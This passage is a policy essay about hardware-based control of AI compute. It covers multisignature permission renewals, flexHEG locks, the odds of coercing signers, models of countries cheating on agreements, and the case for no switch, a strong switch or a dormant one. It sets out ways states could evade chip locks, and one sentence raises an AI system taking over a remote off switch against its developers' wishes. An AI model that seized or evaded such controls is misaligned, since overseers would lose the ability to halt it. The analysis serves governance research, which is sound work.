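Moving machines abroad only changes which government can reach them. In *Building liberal compute*, Grimm argues that American AI companies may want to host some of their compute in Europe, partly because the US government could seize what they keep at home. Grimm also notes that Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

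*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint AI project for countries outside the two leading powers, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. If that figure is right, an agreement without the United States could halt at most about a quarter of the total.

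Belfield (2025) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that access to chips be used as an incentive to join an international agreement. Countries without an internationally certified system for regulating advanced AI could not import advanced chips, and the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs together. This would restrict new purchases, but a country that later broke the agreement would keep the chips it had already bought.

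None of these proposals would leave a host country powerless:

| Proposal | What exists | What people have only designed | What a host country could still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly signatures | Cryptography that requires several signers | The trusted chip and the agreement between the three bodies | Use chips made without the lock |
| Security blocks | Compact circuits for checking signatures | An AI chip that contains thousands of them | Have its own manufacturers leave them out, or put a national laboratory to work on breaking them |
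| Signatures for each training run | Cryptography that requires several signers | Chips that enforce it, and a safe way to inform the signers | Disguise a large run as several smaller ones |
| FlexHEG | Confidential computing, seals and cameras | Enclosures that can resist governments, and shared rules | Claim that some chips are lost and try to unlock them in secret |
| A cluster divided between countries | Training across one company's sites | Joint control by governments | Seize its share and use it |

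### The odds of coercing the signers

Suppose machines can keep running only if three signers all sign each renewal. An attacker who wants to keep the machines running must coerce all three. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of forcing a renewal is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But an attacker who wants to stop the machines needs only one signer to withhold a signature. With the same 10% chance per signer, the chance that all three resist is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of a forced halt is 0.271, or 27.1%.

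Other thresholds give different odds:

| Signatures needed | Chance of a forged renewal | Chance of a forced halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

With three signers, making one kind of attack harder makes the other easier. Adding signers can make both harder. For example, a rule of five out of seven is safer against both than two out of three. This assumes that the seventh signer is as hard to coerce as the first, which may not be true if the scheme has to include weaker institutions.

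Treating both kinds of coercion as equally likely is also a simplification. A thief who copies a signer's key can forge that signer's approval but cannot stop the signer from approving, and the reverse is true of someone who cuts the signer's communications. Under Buterin's scheme, a forged renewal would last only a week, so the attacker would have to keep control of all three signers or their keys.

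The biggest problem is the assumption that the three bodies would be compromised independently. They might buy the same signing equipment, depend on money from the same government, or face the same threats during a war. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that puts all three under an attacker's control, while each signer's total risk stays at 10%. The chance of a forged renewal then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the chance of a forced halt falls slightly, to 25.6%. Governments would also have the strongest reasons to pressure every signer at once during a crisis over dangerous AI.

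### Testing the designs against the older networks

**Does the system stop if people do nothing?** Tor's list of relays expires if its authorities stop signing it, and a weekly permission for chips would expire the same way. FlexHEG rules that last three months would expire too slowly in an emergency. Letting a majority extend the rules would make a halt even harder, since one worried country could no longer force one by refusing to sign. After a few years of weekly renewals, the signers might also automate the signing, and the chips would then keep running until someone intervened.

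**Could someone use the stopping power to take control?** Arbitrum's council could move money out of any account because its signatures could replace the network's code. FlexHEG signers would have a similar power, since their signatures install new software on a processor that sees everything the AI chip sends and receives. An attacker who captured the signers could write rules that slow one country's chips. A signature in Buterin's scheme could only let the hardware run, so an attacker who captured all three bodies could not use their signatures to change what the machines did. A safer flexHEG scheme would use separate keys for renewing permission and for changing the rules, with a long public delay before any rule change took effect.

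**Can members leave with working machines?** Bitcoin's miners left China with machines that worked anywhere. A locked AI chip would stop when its last permission ran out, wherever its owner took it, but existing chips have no such lock. Suppose manufacturers put locks in all new AI chips from tomorrow, the world's total AI compute doubled every year, and nobody retired an old chip. Unlocked chips would make up half the total after one year and 10% after about 3.3 years. Buterin's 90% cut would become possible only then, and a 99% cut after about 6.6 years. Retiring or confiscating older chips would speed this up. Developing the locks would add several years, during which smaller amounts of compute would become more useful.

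A country that could make its own chips could also leave gradually by producing unlocked ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggests that members could deliberately keep it that way.

**Is there time to decide?** Ethereum's participants had time to reverse the DAO theft because the stolen money was stuck for weeks. A dangerous model might not allow that much time, so signers would probably have to stop first and investigate afterwards. That is reasonable for training, since engineers can restart a run from a saved copy. But an all-or-nothing halt would also switch off services people depend on, which would make signers slower to act on early or uncertain evidence.

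Geth's developers chose the default for Ethereum operators who never touched the fork setting. The designers of AI chips would have even more influence, because few owners could inspect or change a circuit. A manufacturer could add a hidden way around the lock for its own government. To catch this, Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the published design. Petrie and colleagues want every part of the flexHEG design to be open to inspection. Inspectors might still miss a mistake, and one shared flaw could unlock or disable every chip at once. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of security block on each chip, including some that do not use cryptography.

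### The case for having no switch

Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* presents the strongest case for having no switch. It describes a hypothetical shared model, much like Long's, spread across part-owners in every jurisdiction who would vote on how it behaved. No government could seize the model by taking over a server or threatening a company.

People who favour this approach can argue that an off switch is dangerous even when its intended owners control it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over compute could help established AI companies shut out competitors, suppress academic and open-source research, or serve authoritarian governments. It says better engineering alone cannot remove the political objections to the most powerful controls. Sastry and colleagues add that hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might take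 over a remote off switch. The Kelp case supports part of this argument, because a court could give orders about the stolen ether only after Arbitrum's council had used its power to take it.

This case is much stronger for running finished models than for training new ones, because training, as Gretzinger notes, still requires expensive, fixed sites that governments can restrict. Having no switch also means accepting the No-Off Problem if the shared model turns out to be dangerous.

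### The case for a strong international switch

People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic think one reckless developer could cause disaster, so they want limits that nobody can escape. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how owners used them, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's AI applications. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues instead for a coalition of democracies that would develop advanced AI together, because each member would insist on checks that kept the others from taking control.

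Sceptics reply that countries would cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to work out when cheating would pay. Two rivals can keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each of them, or race to develop AI. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat would win a race that avoided one, keeping the agreement is better when:

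W × (1 − c) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a country should keep the agreement unless cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection should keep its chance well below that, because the rival could start racing almost immediately. But if winning is worth twice as much, a 56% chance makes cheating worthwhile, so even a small head start could break the agreement. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends heavily on how much leaders want to win, which nobody can measure.

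In the model, locking every country's chips also gives a longer lead to a country that secretly unlocks its own, because the others must first find a way to do the same. Countries that only monitor each other can respond to cheating at once by using their own unrestricted chips. The report therefore concludes that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable than one that chips enforced automatically, provided that monitoring was enough to control the danger.

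### The case for a dormant switch

Others want to build the switch now and use it only in an emergency. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at several rival AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. They were worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

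The best argument for this view is that locks may take years to develop and more years to spread, so a government that waits until an emergency to start work on them would have none to use. Buterin argues that the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm in the meantime.

However, a switch based on expiring permission cannot be completely dormant. The signers have to keep renewing the permission even when there is no emergency, and an attacker could try to coerce them or steal their keys at any time. Manufacturers also could not ship chips with the lock turned off and activate it in an emergency. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner can block any "stop" signal before it reaches the chip, and the same is true of an activation signal.

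The signers could come closer to a dormant switch by granting long permissions in quiet times and short ones when they were worried. Annual renewals would give an attacker fewer chances to cause a halt. But a new, shorter permission would not cancel the one owners already had. If the signers became alarmed a month after granting a one-year permission, they would have to wait 11 months for it to expire.
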